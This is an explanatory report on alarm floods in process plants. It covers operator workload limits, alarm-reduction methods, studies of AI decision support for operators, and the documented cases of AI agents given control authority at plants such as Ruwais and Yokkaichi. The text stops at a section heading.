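People can recognise alarm messages much faster than they can respond to them. In *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, Stanton, Harrison and colleagues had 45 people sort messages from a real power plant as they appeared in a scrolling list. Participants clicked one of four buttons if the message matched a target, or a fifth if it did not. When they had time, they also judged whether pairs of rotated figures matched. New messages arrived every one, four or eight seconds, and 2%, 6% or 10% were targets.

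People were significantly worse at spotting targets when messages came every second than when they came every four or eight seconds, but the two slower rates did not differ significantly. The experiment found no effect of the share of messages that were targets. When a plant removes useless alarms, fewer alarms arrive and a larger share of them are relevant. The experiment separated these two effects, and its results suggest that most of the benefit comes from the slower rate. However, each combination of rate and share had only five participants, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect of the share.

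Even the slowest rate was very high by the standards of a control room. One message every eight seconds is 75 in 10 minutes, and one every four seconds is 150. Stanton and colleagues also cite an experiment by Hollywell and Marshall, who concluded that control-room operators were comfortable with 15 messages a minute, again 150 in 10 minutes, provided they had no other tasks. (Milford Haven's operators received an alarm every 2.3 seconds.)

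These rates are 7.5 to 15 times the 10-alarm threshold, but they don't show that the threshold is too low. The participants only had to recognise each message and could then forget it. They didn't have to find out why a pump had stopped or decide what to do about it, which probably takes most of the time an operator spends on an alarm.

### The dispute over the threshold

In Hand's *How to Build a Better Operator* (2012), Strobhar calls 10 alarms in 10 minutes a very conservative number and suggests that 20 to 25 might be possible with better operators and displays. Strobhar thinks many companies are punishing themselves to meet the 10-alarm limit. *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards* (2015), the journal article on the student study, instead recommends the existing threshold of no more than one alarm a minute.

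EEMUA considers just under 10 alarms in 10 minutes manageable after an upset, and the student results suggest the same. Strobhar also argued that these results seem to contradict EEMUA's description of 10 alarms every 10 minutes as "very likely to be unacceptable", but that description applies to the average rate in normal running, when the operator has other work and the alarms continue all shift.

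The best evidence for keeping the threshold comes from training sessions on realistic plant simulators. Reising, Downs and Bayn (2004) used video of operators responding to upsets to record what they did, how often and for how long, and estimated an average of 49 seconds per alarm. Reising and Montgomery combine this estimate with earlier workload research, which suggests that people should be busy for no more than 80% of the time. That leaves 480 seconds in every ten minutes, enough for 9.8 alarms.

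The table applies the same 80% rule to the pipeline operators, assuming for the moment that their times are all work.

| Time per alarm | Load at 10 alarms | Load at 20 alarms | Load at 30 alarms | Most alarms in 10 minutes at 80% load |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 19 seconds (pipeline simulation, lowest rate) | 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.95 | 25 |
| 26 seconds (pipeline simulation, highest rate) | 0.43 | 0.87 | 1.30 | 18 |
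| 49 seconds (filmed upset training) | 0.82 | 1.63 | 2.45 | 9.8 |

The limits of 18 and 25 are close to Strobhar's suggestion, and 9.8 is almost exactly the EEMUA figure. The two sides could agree on how busy an operator should be and still disagree about the threshold, because they assume different times per alarm.

For a refinery or chemical plant, 49 seconds is probably the better starting point, because it comes from operators working through upsets on plant simulators. An average of 19 seconds leaves little time for diagnosis, which suggests that most of the pipeline alarms needed fairly simple responses. The 49-second figure is still a modelled average, and some alarms take far longer. Both sides also have commercial interests. Refiners help fund Strobhar's consortium and save money if the limit is higher. Reising worked for Honeywell and Hollifield for PAS, companies that sell control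 or alarm systems and services.

Hollifield thinks the limit depends on the kind of alarm. If a pump has stopped, the operator restarts it or starts the spare, and can deal with several such alarms in 10 minutes. A high level in a tank with three inlets and three outlets is much harder. Any one or more of the six flows could be wrong, which gives 2⁶ − 1 = 63 combinations, and the operator has to compare the trends of all six with what they should be at that moment. Hollifield estimates that an operator might handle only a few alarms like this in an hour. By that estimate, 10 alarms in 10 minutes is possible only for a short time, and only if the alarms are simple.

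The threshold also can't account for fatigue or differences between people. Research for Strobhar's consortium found that operators' error rates stayed steady for eight days of work and doubled on the ninth. A plant might eventually detect overload from an operator's behaviour. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) identified some behavioural measures that help predict whether an operator will respond correctly to an alarm.

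### Why a linked upset can lower the limit

The load formula treats each alarm as a separate job. In a real upset, many alarms have the same cause, and the operator's main job is to find it. When the heated vessel's outlet valve jams, about seven alarms sound in the seven minutes before the trip. At 19 seconds each, they would take 133 of the 420 seconds, a load of about a third. But an operator could quickly investigate low flow at the column, then low level there, then falling product flow, and still let the vessel trip, because none of those responses would cut the feed or free the valve.

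Finding the cause takes time, and most of that time doesn't depend on how many alarms have sounded. If diagnosis takes *D* seconds, the formula becomes

load = (*D* + *n* × *s*) / 600

An operator who spends 20 seconds on each alarm and has nothing to diagnose reaches a load of 1 at 30 alarms in 10 minutes. If diagnosis takes five of those minutes, the operator reaches it at 15 alarms. These times are illustrative, but they show how a limit measured with separate alarms can be much too high for an upset with a hidden cause.

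Additional alarms can also slow diagnosis. *Alarm initiated activities* (Stanton, 1994) gives the example of an alarm for an overheated pump. The pump may be faulty, the vessel supplying it may be empty, the pipe may be blocked or leaking, or someone may have left a valve closed. The operator has to think of each possibility and check it. If other alarms depend on the same fault, causes and effects become hard to tell apart, especially where feedback connects them.

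Stanton also describes experiments by Moray and Rotenberg on how people manage faults in a simulated process. While dealing with one fault, the subjects would not act on another, even after noticing it. They also looked at a fault many times before doing anything about it. Working on one fault at a time can be sensible, because someone who switches between problems may forget important details of the first. But a second, more serious fault may then have to wait, even if its alarm is clear.

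Linked alarms can also take *less* work than the same number of unrelated ones. In a 1972 study by Duncan, cited by Stanton and colleagues, skilled operators faced seven simultaneous alarms but never appeared to use more than four, and often used only one. An operator who has seen an outlet valve jam before might recognise the pattern at once and deal with all 13 of its alarms by cutting the feed. The limit is probably higher for familiar upsets than for unfamiliar ones, even at the same alarm rate.

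In a large upset, operators have to ignore most of the alarms. Chemical Processing's *How Good Are Techniques For Handling Abnormal Situations?* describes a test with 11 operators from a Canadian ethylene plant. A simulated compressor trip produced about 250 alarms on an unrationalised alarm system, and operators without automated help had to make about 120 control moves to isolate the plant. They also had to discover that a valve shown as closed was open, a problem much like the one at Milford Haven. At 19 seconds each, 250 alarms would take 79 minutes, but the longest scenario lasted 45. Fitting just the control moves into 45 minutes would require one about every 22 seconds.

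The experiments therefore give little reason to raise the threshold for process plants. Ten alarms in 10 minutes is about right as an average for an upset, but a hard diagnosis can overload an operator at a much lower rate. A plant also can't find its own limit simply by asking operators how well they cope. In Chemical Processing's *Plant Assesses Alarm Displays*, 45 working operators from Sasol's plants in South Africa had to identify the underlying problems during simulated floods averaging 110 alarms per 10 minutes. Some thought they were doing better when they had noticed fewer alarms.

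## Reducing and summarising alarms, and what AI advice does for operators

Plants can do little to make operators faster, so they try to reduce the number of alarms operators have to read. The simplest methods change how a single alarm behaves and infer almost nothing about the plant. The most advanced analyse the whole alarm list to identify a likely cause. Methods that infer more can save operators more work, but their mistakes are also more misleading.

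### Deadbands and delays

A delay holds an alarm back until the measurement has stayed past its limit for a set time. Take the noisy level reading again, which falls above or below 66 kmol with equal probability every second and sets off 15 alarms a minute. If the alarm needs *n* readings in a row above the limit, a new one starts only when a reading below the limit is followed by *n* above it. At any given reading, the chance of this is

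(½)ⁿ⁺¹

Without a delay, *n* is 1 and the chance is ¼, as before. With *n* = 10, the chance falls to 1 in 2,048, so the alarm sounds about once every 34 minutes. The delay also makes a genuine high-level alarm sound nine seconds late, which matters little when the trip is three and a half minutes away. A long delay can be more harmful, because no alarm sounds for a real excursion that ends before the delay does, such as a brief pressure spike.

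A deadband hides repeated crossings of the alarm limit, though it doesn't delay the first alarm. If the alarm sounds at 66 kmol and clears only below 65, it stays on whether the level then holds steady at 65.5 kmol or keeps crossing 66. Losing that distinction usually matters little. The most frequent alarm at Toledo was a useful clue simply because it was on. With a deadband it would have stayed on, and the alarm list would have been much shorter.

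### Alarm rationalisation

In alarm rationalisation, engineers and operators review the alarms before any upset and ask what the operator should do about each one. In the jammed-valve example, they would probably remove one of the two low-flow alarms, because both meters measure the same stream.

A review can also remove useful alarms. The mismatch alarm is the only one of the 13 that directly identifies the fault, but a strict team might delete it for having no response, since the operator can't free a jammed valve from the console. The team should keep it and write down a response, such as cutting the feed and sending someone to the valve.

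The largest recent claim for this kind of work comes from Romania's Petromidia refinery, where alarm floods were routine and some alarms never cleared. *Emerson helps Romania's largest refinery reduce control system alarms by over 95%* (Hydrocarbon Processing, 2026) describes how staff used Emerson's software to find the most frequent and longest-standing alarms and to check changes to alarm limits, priorities and suppression. The refinery's alarm rates now meet the EEMUA guideline. If that means about one alarm every 10 minutes, the 95% reduction implies an earlier average of at least 20 every 10 minutes.

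This is a supplier's account of a customer's success, and its headline figure measures total alarm volume. Total volume can fall sharply while floods continue, as happened at one site in Reising and Montgomery's survey.

### Suppression by plant state

Software can hide alarms when the plant enters a state in which they are expected. After the heated vessel trips, it could hide the alarms for the stopped feed pump, low feed flow, low heating, cold vessel and lack of hydrogen, and leave only the trip alarm. That reduces the total from 13 to eight. This method doesn't hide the other seven because they sound before the trip, while the plant is still in its normal running state.

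The software has to work out the state from the plant's signals, which may be wrong, as the valve signal was at Milford Haven. A rule can also be bad even when the software identifies the state correctly. At Toledo, a rule that treated the bypassed coker gas plant as out of service could have hidden the same high-level alarms that an operator shelved by hand.

A safer rule hides only the alarms that the plant's current state explains, and adds alarms for conditions that should be impossible in that state. After a trip, for example, it would hide the alarm for low feed flow but raise one if feed continued to flow. It would also raise an alarm for liquid in a tower that should contain only vapour.

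### Matching a live flood to past ones

If a plant has recorded earlier alarm floods and their causes, software can look for the one most similar to the current flood. It can then show the operator what caused the earlier flood and which responses worked, without hiding any alarms. A common way to compare floods is to adapt the Smith–Waterman algorithm, which biologists use to compare DNA sequences.

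Let *aᵢ* be the *i*th alarm in the live list and *bⱼ* the *j*th alarm in a past list. The software fills in a table of scores *S*, starting from zeros along the top and left edges:

*S*(*i*, *j*) = max { 0, *S*(*i*−1, *j*−1) + *m*, *S*(*i*−1, *j*) − 1, *S*(*i*, *j*−1) − 1 }

Here *m* is 2 if *aᵢ* and *bⱼ* are the same alarm and −1 if they differ. The second option pairs the two alarms. The last two skip an alarm in one of the lists and subtract 1. The zero lets a match start anywhere, so unrelated alarms at the beginning don't lower its score. The highest score in the table measures how similar the lists are.

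Suppose the live alarm list shows low outlet flow, high level and low column level. In a past flood caused by a jammed valve, the mismatch alarm sounded as well. The columns below show the past flood and the rows show the live one.

| | Low outlet flow | Valve mismatch | High level | Low column level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low outlet flow | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| High level | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
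| Low column level | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

The best match scores 2 for each of the three shared alarms and loses 1 for skipping the mismatch alarm, for a total of 5. If the plant also has a record of a flood caused by a blocked outlet pipe, with exactly the three alarms in the live list, that flood scores 6, so the software would suggest a blocked pipe.

It may well be right. But if the valve has jammed and its position signal wrongly shows that it moved, the mismatch alarm won't sound and the better match will be the wrong cause. The operator might still avoid the trip, because cutting the feed is right in both cases, but the person sent outside would check the pipe first.

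The score also depends on the order of the alarms. If the last two live alarms arrive in reverse order, the match with the jammed valve falls from 5 to 3. Alarms only seconds apart can easily swap places in a real flood, so practical versions need to allow for swaps between alarms that sound almost together.

The method is weakest when the fault is new. Some past flood will always score highest, so unless the software requires a minimum score, the operator may not realise that the fault is new to the plant. The largest upsets are rare, so they have the fewest past examples.

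### Language-model summaries

A language model can explain an alarm flood without data from an earlier flood with the same cause. It can combine the alarm list with measurements, drawings and procedures, and write, for example, that the outlet valve has probably jammed, that the level will reach its trip in six minutes, and that the operator should cut the feed. If it is correct, this is the most useful output of any of these methods, but it also involves the most inference.

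Control-system suppliers already sell such tools. Emerson's *Meet the Ovation Alarm Insight Agent*, a 2026 datasheet, describes software that reads the alarm stream, summarises the main causes of a flood, and shows the operator what is happening, why it matters and what to check first. It also proposes ways to remove nuisance alarms, for engineers to review. The model runs on the plant's own hardware and leaves the existing alarm display unchanged. The datasheet lists faster responses and less mental effort as benefits but gives no measurements of either, or of how often the software identifies the right cause.

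Electricity networks have a similar alarm problem. *Al Lar Ma* (Kelly, Shah and colleagues, 2026), from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) and North Carolina State University, presents a language-model application for live operational data, alarms and network analysis. It also draws on knowledge graphs, which are databases of how things are connected. Grid operators face different faults and remedies from refinery operators, so even good results from a grid would need repeating in a process plant.

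In *A Large Language Model Enhanced Fault Diagnosis Framework for Chemical Processes* (2026), Liang and Sin connected ten language models in turn to fault classifiers for the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant. The classifiers are neural networks that take 52 plant measurements and give a probability for each fault. The language model first queries a single network and reports the fault if that network's top probability is at least 95%. Otherwise it queries a group of networks and also reports the alternatives to the operator. On difficult faults, the single network was right 68% of the time and the group about 74%.

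Liang and Sin tested each model on 100 cases, half of them uncertain, and had another language model grade the reports. The leading commercial models generally followed the procedure and received high grades, while several open models did much worse. Parameter count did not predict performance well. The tested models are now at least a generation old, and current ones would probably follow the procedure more reliably. But a language model that writes better reports still can't correct a classifier that has picked the wrong fault unless it also examines the plant data.

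The quality grades depend little on whether the diagnosis is correct. One published report listed fault 15 as the most likely, at about 30%, followed by fault 21 at 29% and fault 9 at 12%, and recommended checking for signs of each. It received half marks for accuracy, which under the scoring rules means that the true fault was only among the alternatives, but five out of five for quality. The quality grade is defensible because the report stated its uncertainty clearly, but an operator in an alarm flood would have had three faults to investigate, with a wrong one at the top of the list. Liang and Sin had no operators read the reports, so the grades don't measure whether the reports would save time.

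A second fault is the main thing a summary can hide. If a cooling-water pump fails during the jammed-valve upset, a model may attribute the pump's alarm to the valve, along with the other 13 alarms. A useful summary would therefore separately list any alarm its explanation doesn't account for.

### Whether operators lose information

Some people object to alarm reduction because it takes information away from the person who has to diagnose the fault. An engineer presumably had a reason for adding each alarm, and nobody can be sure in advance which one will matter.

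The usual reply is that the operator loses very little when an alarm is hidden. The measurement behind it is still on the displays, and the alarm itself can remain in a log. In a flood, operators can't use most of the alarms anyway, and Stanton and colleagues found that people spot relevant messages better when messages arrive more slowly.

This reply is convincing for deadbands, short delays and the removal of duplicates, because the alarms they remove carry almost no extra information. It is less convincing for suppression by plant state. Operators who don't know that the software has hidden an alarm are unlikely to search a log for it, so the display should at least show how many alarms are hidden and let the operator bring them back.

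Emerson describes adding a summary and leaving the alarm list unchanged, which avoids the objection. But the operator then has more to read, and one who doubts the summary has to read the alarms as well. Experiments with people are needed to tell whether the summary helps overall, and the best one here used a simulated formaldehyde plant.

### The formaldehyde-plant experiment

Researchers from the Politecnico di Torino, Technological University Dublin and several partners asked 92 volunteers to run a simulated plant that turns methanol and air into formaldehyde. It had 80 possible alarms, some of them irrelevant. The researchers divided the volunteers into four groups of 23, and each group after the first had everything the previous one had, or a replacement for it:

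- The baseline group had alarms in no order of importance and procedures on paper.
- The second group had rationalised alarms, still with paper procedures.
- The third had rationalised alarms and on-screen procedures.
- The fourth had both of these and AI support.

"Rationalised" meant mainly that the display showed which alarms mattered. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*, describe a colour scheme of red for critical alarms, orange for medium and yellow for low.

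Most participants were master's students in chemical engineering, with a few staff members, and their average age was 25. After an hour of training, each person dealt with three faults lasting 15 to 18 minutes apiece. In the first, the controller that maintains pressure in the methanol tank failed, and the participant had to set the nitrogen flow by hand. In the second, the nitrogen supply itself failed. The participant had to switch to a backup, which took two minutes to start, and slow the methanol pump in the meantime.

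The third fault caused an alarm flood. A temperature controller in the heat recovery section failed, and nobody could repair it from the control room. The participant had to call a supervisor, who sent someone into the plant, and then keep the reactor from overheating until the 18th minute.

#### How the AI chose its advice

The AI support was not a language model. Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, explain that it used a probability model built from the plant's physical equations. If the nitrogen controller was in automatic but the flow was low, the two readings conflicted, and the model looked for a fault that would explain both. It then predicted the next 10 minutes in one-minute steps and compared the possible actions by their expected utility:

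*EU*(*a*) = Σ *U*(*a*, *h*) · *P*(*h* | evidence)

The sum runs over the possible faults *h*. *P* is the probability of each fault given the readings, and *U* is the value of taking action *a* if that fault is the real one. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the controller has failed and a 20% chance that the supply has. Adjusting the flow by hand costs nothing in the first case but loses a $1 million tank in the second, so its expected cost is $200,000. If switching to the backup costs $50,000 either way, the model recommends the backup. Of these figures, only the tank's value is close to one in the study. Because the best action doesn't always match the most likely fault, an operator who sees both together may think the advice contradicts itself.

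The probability model could recommend only a range, such as a nitrogen flow of 4 to 7 cubic metres an hour. A reinforcement learning controller then picked a single value, such as 5.6. If that value fell outside the range, the display showed only the range. The participant also saw the suspected fault, its possible consequences and a shortened procedure, often before the first alarm. The participant had to carry out every step personally.

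#### Recovery and errors

*Managing the unexpected* compares each group with the one before it, using the records of 87 participants. The table lists the main statistically significant differences.

| Added support | Two simpler faults | Fault with alarm flood |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rationalised alarms | Fewer alarms in the first fault | Fewer errors; reactor under control for longer; more alarms acknowledged and silenced |
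| On-screen procedures | Faster response to the first fault; fewer poor and fewer excellent performances in the second | Fewer alarms acknowledged |
| AI support | Faster reaction and recovery, fewer alarms and better overall performance in both; less serious consequences in the second | More alarms acknowledged |

AI support clearly made people faster at the two simpler faults. It also prevented some alarms, which none of the display methods can do, because participants corrected the problem before it set off more. But it didn't significantly reduce errors in any of the three faults. Nearly everyone succeeded at the first fault without it, so there was hardly any room for improvement there.

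During the alarm flood, an error meant letting the reactor reach its highest temperature alarm. Only rationalised alarms significantly reduced these errors. The simulator raised about the same number of alarms for the baseline and second groups, so the benefit apparently came from knowing which alarms to deal with. Consistent with this, Amazu and colleagues report that some people in the baseline group followed the wrong procedure because they couldn't tell which alarm was most critical.

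The error result alone is not very strong evidence. If rationalised alarms made no difference, a gap this large would still appear by chance about 3% of the time, and with 31 such tests comparing those two groups, one or two would be expected to look significant by luck. The longer control of the reactor is stronger evidence, and it also favours rationalised alarms. The discussion in *Managing the unexpected* treats the longer time as a slower response, but for this fault the study defines it as survival time, so longer is better. However, the baseline group scored higher for accuracy in the flood. Accuracy here means closeness to a fixed value in the written procedure, which isn't necessarily the best setting at a given moment.

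The study also fitted two statistical models to estimate each group's chance of success. In each cell below, the first figure comes from a Bayesian network and the second from a logistic regression.

| Group | Pressure controller | Nitrogen supply | Alarm flood |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 99% / 94% | 69% / 79% | 22% / 31% |
| Rationalised alarms | 99% / 96% | 87% / 84% | 52% / 38% |
| On-screen procedures | 99% / 96% | 86% / 87% | 36% / 43% |
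| AI support | 98% / 97% | 91% / 89% | 31% / 45% |

The two models give different results for the alarm flood. The Bayesian network puts the group with rationalised alarms and paper procedures well ahead, while the regression puts the group with AI support slightly ahead. The regression is less informative here because it has a single coefficient for the group, apparently numbered from one to four, so it can hardly show success rising with the second group and then falling. The Bayesian result doesn't establish that screens and AI made people perform worse, since neither the step from paper to screen nor the step from screen to AI produced a significant difference in actual errors during the flood. No group's estimated chance of success was much above 50%.

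Published tests compare only neighbouring groups, so they don't directly show whether AI support improved on the baseline, or whether it would have helped people working with rationalised alarms and paper procedures.

#### Workload and awareness

Mietkiewicz and colleagues used a standard questionnaire to compare workload in the AI group and the on-screen procedures group. The groups did not differ in overall workload, mental demand, time pressure or effort, but frustration was significantly lower with AI support. Heart rates also tended to be lower with AI support, though this result was exactly at the usual threshold for significance in one statistical test and short of it in another. The abstract's claim that the system can reduce cognitive workload therefore rests on lower frustration and a possible drop in heart rate.

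The AI group also seemed to understand the situation less well. During each fault, a researcher asked participants what was happening, what they intended to do and what they expected next. The AI group scored significantly lower, which Mietkiewicz and colleagues attribute to over-reliance on the advice. The groups did not differ when participants rated their own awareness in a questionnaire after each fault.

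The lower score may partly reflect the wording and timing of the questions. Amazu and colleagues list separate questions for the AI group, including one about what the AI's suggestion was about, while the others had to say which alarm to check first and why. The AI group also got its first question as early as the second minute, whereas many others got theirs around the sixth. People naturally explain a problem less well when they have had less time to look at it.

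#### Trust in the advice

Only the fourth group could judge the AI, and the groups' opinions of their other aids differed little. In *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues found that the group with rationalised alarms and paper procedures rated its procedures slightly higher than the other groups did.

Amazu and colleagues report that many people in the AI group preferred the on-screen procedures to the AI's advice. Some turned to the AI only when they no longer had time for the full procedure, and several didn't notice its suggestions at first. Others tried to follow both. When the two seemed to conflict, participants became confused and stopped using the AI. Some who followed the AI's advice skipped essential steps and failed to fix the fault.

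Questionnaire results in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) suggest that participants who trusted the AI more reacted faster and had lower pulse rates. Those who followed its recommended values closely tended to have better awareness of the situation, which is some evidence against the idea that relying on the advice makes people stop thinking. But Abbas and colleagues looked for any correlation above 0.4 among dozens of measures, and with about 23 people in the group, a single correlation of that size is barely distinguishable from chance.

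Their combined score for overall performance also deserves little weight, because the group without AI scored better in the preprint of the same analysis, *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024), while the group with AI scored better in the journal version. In both versions, the AI group was faster, and the consequences for the plant, averaged over the three faults, were nearly the same in the two groups.

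#### What this implies for working operators

Experienced operators would probably benefit less from rationalised alarms than these students did, because they already know many of the alarms that matter. Grouping alarms by priority also helped the professionals less in the pipeline experiments. The AI's speed advantage might shrink for the same reason. But experienced operators may be better at noticing when the advice is wrong, and an hour of training is very little time to learn when to trust it.

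The flood was also a hard test for this AI. Nobody at the console could repair the fault, so a quick diagnosis helped less than in the other two cases, and the AI could mainly suggest cooling settings while the alarms kept arriving. None of the participants managed to concentrate on the reactor alarm alone, even though the supervisor had told them to. A system that also summarised the other alarms might have helped more, but the experiment did not test one. The experiment is also only indirect evidence about language-model tools.

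Amazu and colleagues recommend that operators try to solve the problem first and ask for the AI's suggestions only if they need them. This would reduce clutter and might preserve their understanding of the plant, but it would also lose much of the measured benefit, because the AI group did best when the advice arrived early enough to prevent the next alarm. A reasonable compromise might be to show early advice for familiar faults with a clear remedy, and to merge it with the written procedure so that the operator never has to choose between two sets of instructions.

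## What AI agents are allowed to do in working plants

Like the AI in the formaldehyde experiment, most AI products for control rooms in late 2026 can only advise. A few plants let AI change the process itself. The table lists the better-documented cases, roughly from least to most authority.

| Site or product | What the AI does | Who makes the change | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evonik Oxeno, Marl and Antwerp | Recommends energy-saving operating points | Operator | In use |
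| Emerson's Ovation agents, for power and water plants | Diagnose problems and recommend actions | Operator, or the agent with approval | Early deployments; launch planned for autumn 2026 |
| Borouge, Ruwais | Detects and corrects abnormal situations | AI | Proof of concept |
| Aramco gas plant, Fadhili | Controls acid gas removal | AI | Running; results still preliminary in October 2025 |
| ENEOS Materials, Yokkaichi | Sets two valves on one distillation column | AI | Routine use |

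Almost all the evidence comes from the companies that sell these systems or have bought them.

### Systems that only advise

In November 2026 Evonik described an advisory system that helps operators separate 1-butene from similar molecules, which takes a lot of energy. The system reads live plant data and recommends an efficient way to run the process, and the operator decides whether to follow the recommendation. To build it, engineers simulated more than a million operating scenarios with a physical model too slow to use at the console, then trained AI models to reproduce the results in a fraction of a second. In the first applications, steam use per unit of product fell by about 6%. Evonik hopes for a reduction of 9–18% in the long term.

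*Emerson Expands Ovation AI Portfolio with New Intelligent Agents* (Emerson, 2026) announces five agents that can do slightly more, and plans for 28 others. One is the alarm summariser described earlier. The others work out why an automatic start-up sequence has stalled, trace the causes of trips, watch for failing equipment and find badly performing control loops. They run in the background and act only with human approval. In Emerson's main example, an agent took seconds to find the unmet condition holding up a sequence, which would previously have taken hours. Nearly all of that saving comes from the diagnosis, so waiting for a person to approve the remedy loses little of it.

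News about AI agents in the process industries is often unrelated to control. For example, *Emerson adds AI agents to engineering, production software* (Cassels, 2026) describes agents for Aspen HYSYS and Unified PIMS, which engineers and planners use away from the console.

### The trial at Ruwais

Borouge, a petrochemicals company with a large complex at Ruwais in Abu Dhabi, has made the boldest claim for an agent that handles upsets. In *Honeywell and Borouge Launch AI-Powered Autonomous Petrochemical Operations in UAE* (2025), Honeywell announced that the two companies would test autonomous operation there. Borouge ran trials during 2025. On 7 January 2026, in *Honeywell Powers Industry-First AI Autonomous Energy Facility*, it announced that it had completed the proof of concept. In June 2026 Honeywell launched Experion Cognition, the control-system platform it had demonstrated at the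 site.

Ford (2026) writes in Honeywell's *Industrial AI Is Ready for More Authority* that the agent identified and corrected abnormal situations on its own, "with minimal operator oversight". Ford also calls the operation closed-loop, which normally means that the agent's output reached the plant without a person entering it. That would give the agent much more authority than the advisory products have.

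The announcements don't name any abnormal situation that the agent detected, or any setpoint, valve or pump that it changed. The agent may have adjusted setpoints within narrow limits or had much more freedom. "Minimal oversight" could mean that the operators approved a few important actions, watched without approving anything, or stepped in occasionally when the agent was wrong.

The figures in the January announcement were also for potential rather than measured gains. PROCESS Worldwide's *Borouge Completes Proof of Concept for AI-Powered Autonomous Operations* reports that the results indicated the potential to raise efficiency by up to 20%, cut downtime by 20% and lower operating costs by up to 15%. Energy Connects' *Borouge completes AI proof of concept in Ruwais* leaves out the word "potential", which makes the same numbers look like measured results.

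The trial was completed a little over six months after it was announced, so it could hardly have measured the downtime figure. Suppose a unit averages five unplanned stops a year and an agent prevents one. If stops occur at random, the unit would have four or fewer in about 44% of years even without the agent.

According to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026), Borouge planned to hold more demonstrations and assess whether to extend the technology to its other facilities. So the Ruwais demonstration is evidence that a company let an agent act on a live plant, but not that an agent now runs the complex.

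Honeywell planned to start selling Experion Cognition in the third quarter of 2026, but public confirmation that it did so is hard to find. In late October it launched Forge Plant Cognition, a separate industrial AI platform with a similar name (dpa-AFX, *Honeywell Launches Forge Plant Cognition*, 2026).

### Warning before the alarm

Honeywell's most specific claim is about early warning. Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition for Borouge International* reports that the platform made predictions an average of 5 to 10 minutes before alarm incidents in multiple pilots. Ford separately reports that Experion Operations Assistant, an advisory tool at TotalEnergies' Port Arthur refinery in Texas, predicted potential alarm incidents *up to* 10 minutes ahead.

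In the heated vessel, the high-level alarm sounds about three and a half minutes before the trip, so a warning five minutes earlier would more than double the time to act.

But if the outlet valve jams suddenly, no such warning is possible. The level rises from 60 to 66 kmol in 3.6 minutes, so five minutes before the alarm the valve is still working and there is nothing to detect. If the outlet only partly clogs, and 10 kmol an hour more enters than leaves, the same rise takes 36 minutes and software could easily predict the alarm. The claimed average therefore probably reflects slow disturbances, or faults that take a while to affect the measurement that triggers the alarm. The sudden failures that begin many alarm floods would get less warning or none.

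The value of the warnings also depends on how many are false, and Honeywell's published claims include neither a false-alarm rate nor the share of alarms that the software missed. Suppose a console receives six alarms an hour, and the software predicts all six but also makes six false predictions. Even if the operator prevents every real alarm, the console now shows 12 messages an hour instead of six. An agent that acts on the predictions would save the operator from reading them, but it could intervene unnecessarily each time a prediction is false.

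### Two valves at Yokkaichi

The longest record of AI in direct control comes from a plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, run by ENEOS Materials, a synthetic-rubber company that was part of JSR until April 2022. The AI controls a distillation column that purifies butadiene, the raw material for the rubber.

Operators used to adjust two of the column's valves by hand about every 15 minutes. They had to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible in place of steam, and rain or a sudden change in temperature could disturb the balance. Ordinary control loops and advanced control had both failed to automate the job.

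The AI is a reinforcement learning controller that Yokogawa, a Japanese control-system supplier, developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. It sets the two valves itself, the most direct of the four degrees of authority. But it only replaces a repetitive manual task on one column, and leaves the working control loops alone. In Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, which Yokogawa sponsored, ENEOS Materials manager Yoshiro Sakura said the company deliberately chose a job that conventional control could not do.

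The companies gave the AI control in stages:

1. Yokogawa trained it on a simulator of the plant.
2. Engineers checked its behaviour against past data, including periods when problems had occurred, and against live data.
3. For six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and typed the valve settings they accepted into the control system.
4. The AI then set the valves itself.

Yokogawa (2022) reports that the AI controlled the column for 35 consecutive days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. At their old pace, operators would have made 3,360 rounds of adjustments in that time. All the product met its specification, and people had little to do but monitor. After a maintenance shutdown, the test resumed and ran for about another year, during which outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 °C. Yokogawa (2023) then announced that ENEOS Materials had formally adopted the system.

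Fixed rules limit what the AI can do with the valves, and the plant's existing alarms, interlocks and emergency shutdown remain active. Operators can also stop the AI and return to conventional operation. For these two valves, that presumably means adjusting them by hand again, because no conventional loop could control them.

In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls getting several phone calls during the 35 days from operators who asked permission to switch the AI off because it was moving the valves in ways they had never thought of. Nobody took over, and the moves evidently worked, but the operators could not tell from the moves alone whether the AI was controlling the plant well or malfunctioning. Staff at the plant are now comfortable with the AI, and one puts its reliability at 100%.

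The best-known result is a 40% cut in steam use compared with manual control. Yokogawa explains in a footnote that this refers only to the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, not to all of the plant's steam. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the saving required autonomy. Operators might have saved nearly as much steam by typing in the AI's recommendations, though they would have had to enter settings every 15 minutes. Evonik's operators saved steam this way on a smaller scale.

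Yokogawa's accounts also differ on how well the AI handles changes to the plant. In 2023 the company announced that the same model could remain in use after modifications during a maintenance shutdown. In a later interview feature, it wrote that a new and more stable version started up in April 2022, after the plant's scheduled maintenance. These may be different shutdowns, but if they are the same one, the new version weakens the claim that the same model could remain in use.

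This is good evidence that AI can take over a well-chosen routine task for years, but much weaker evidence about how it handles upsets. The AI keeps the level within about 5% of its target, which may well prevent some alarms. However, neither company's account gives alarm rates from before and after the AI took over, or describes what the AI did during a major equipment failure.

### From one column to a gas plant

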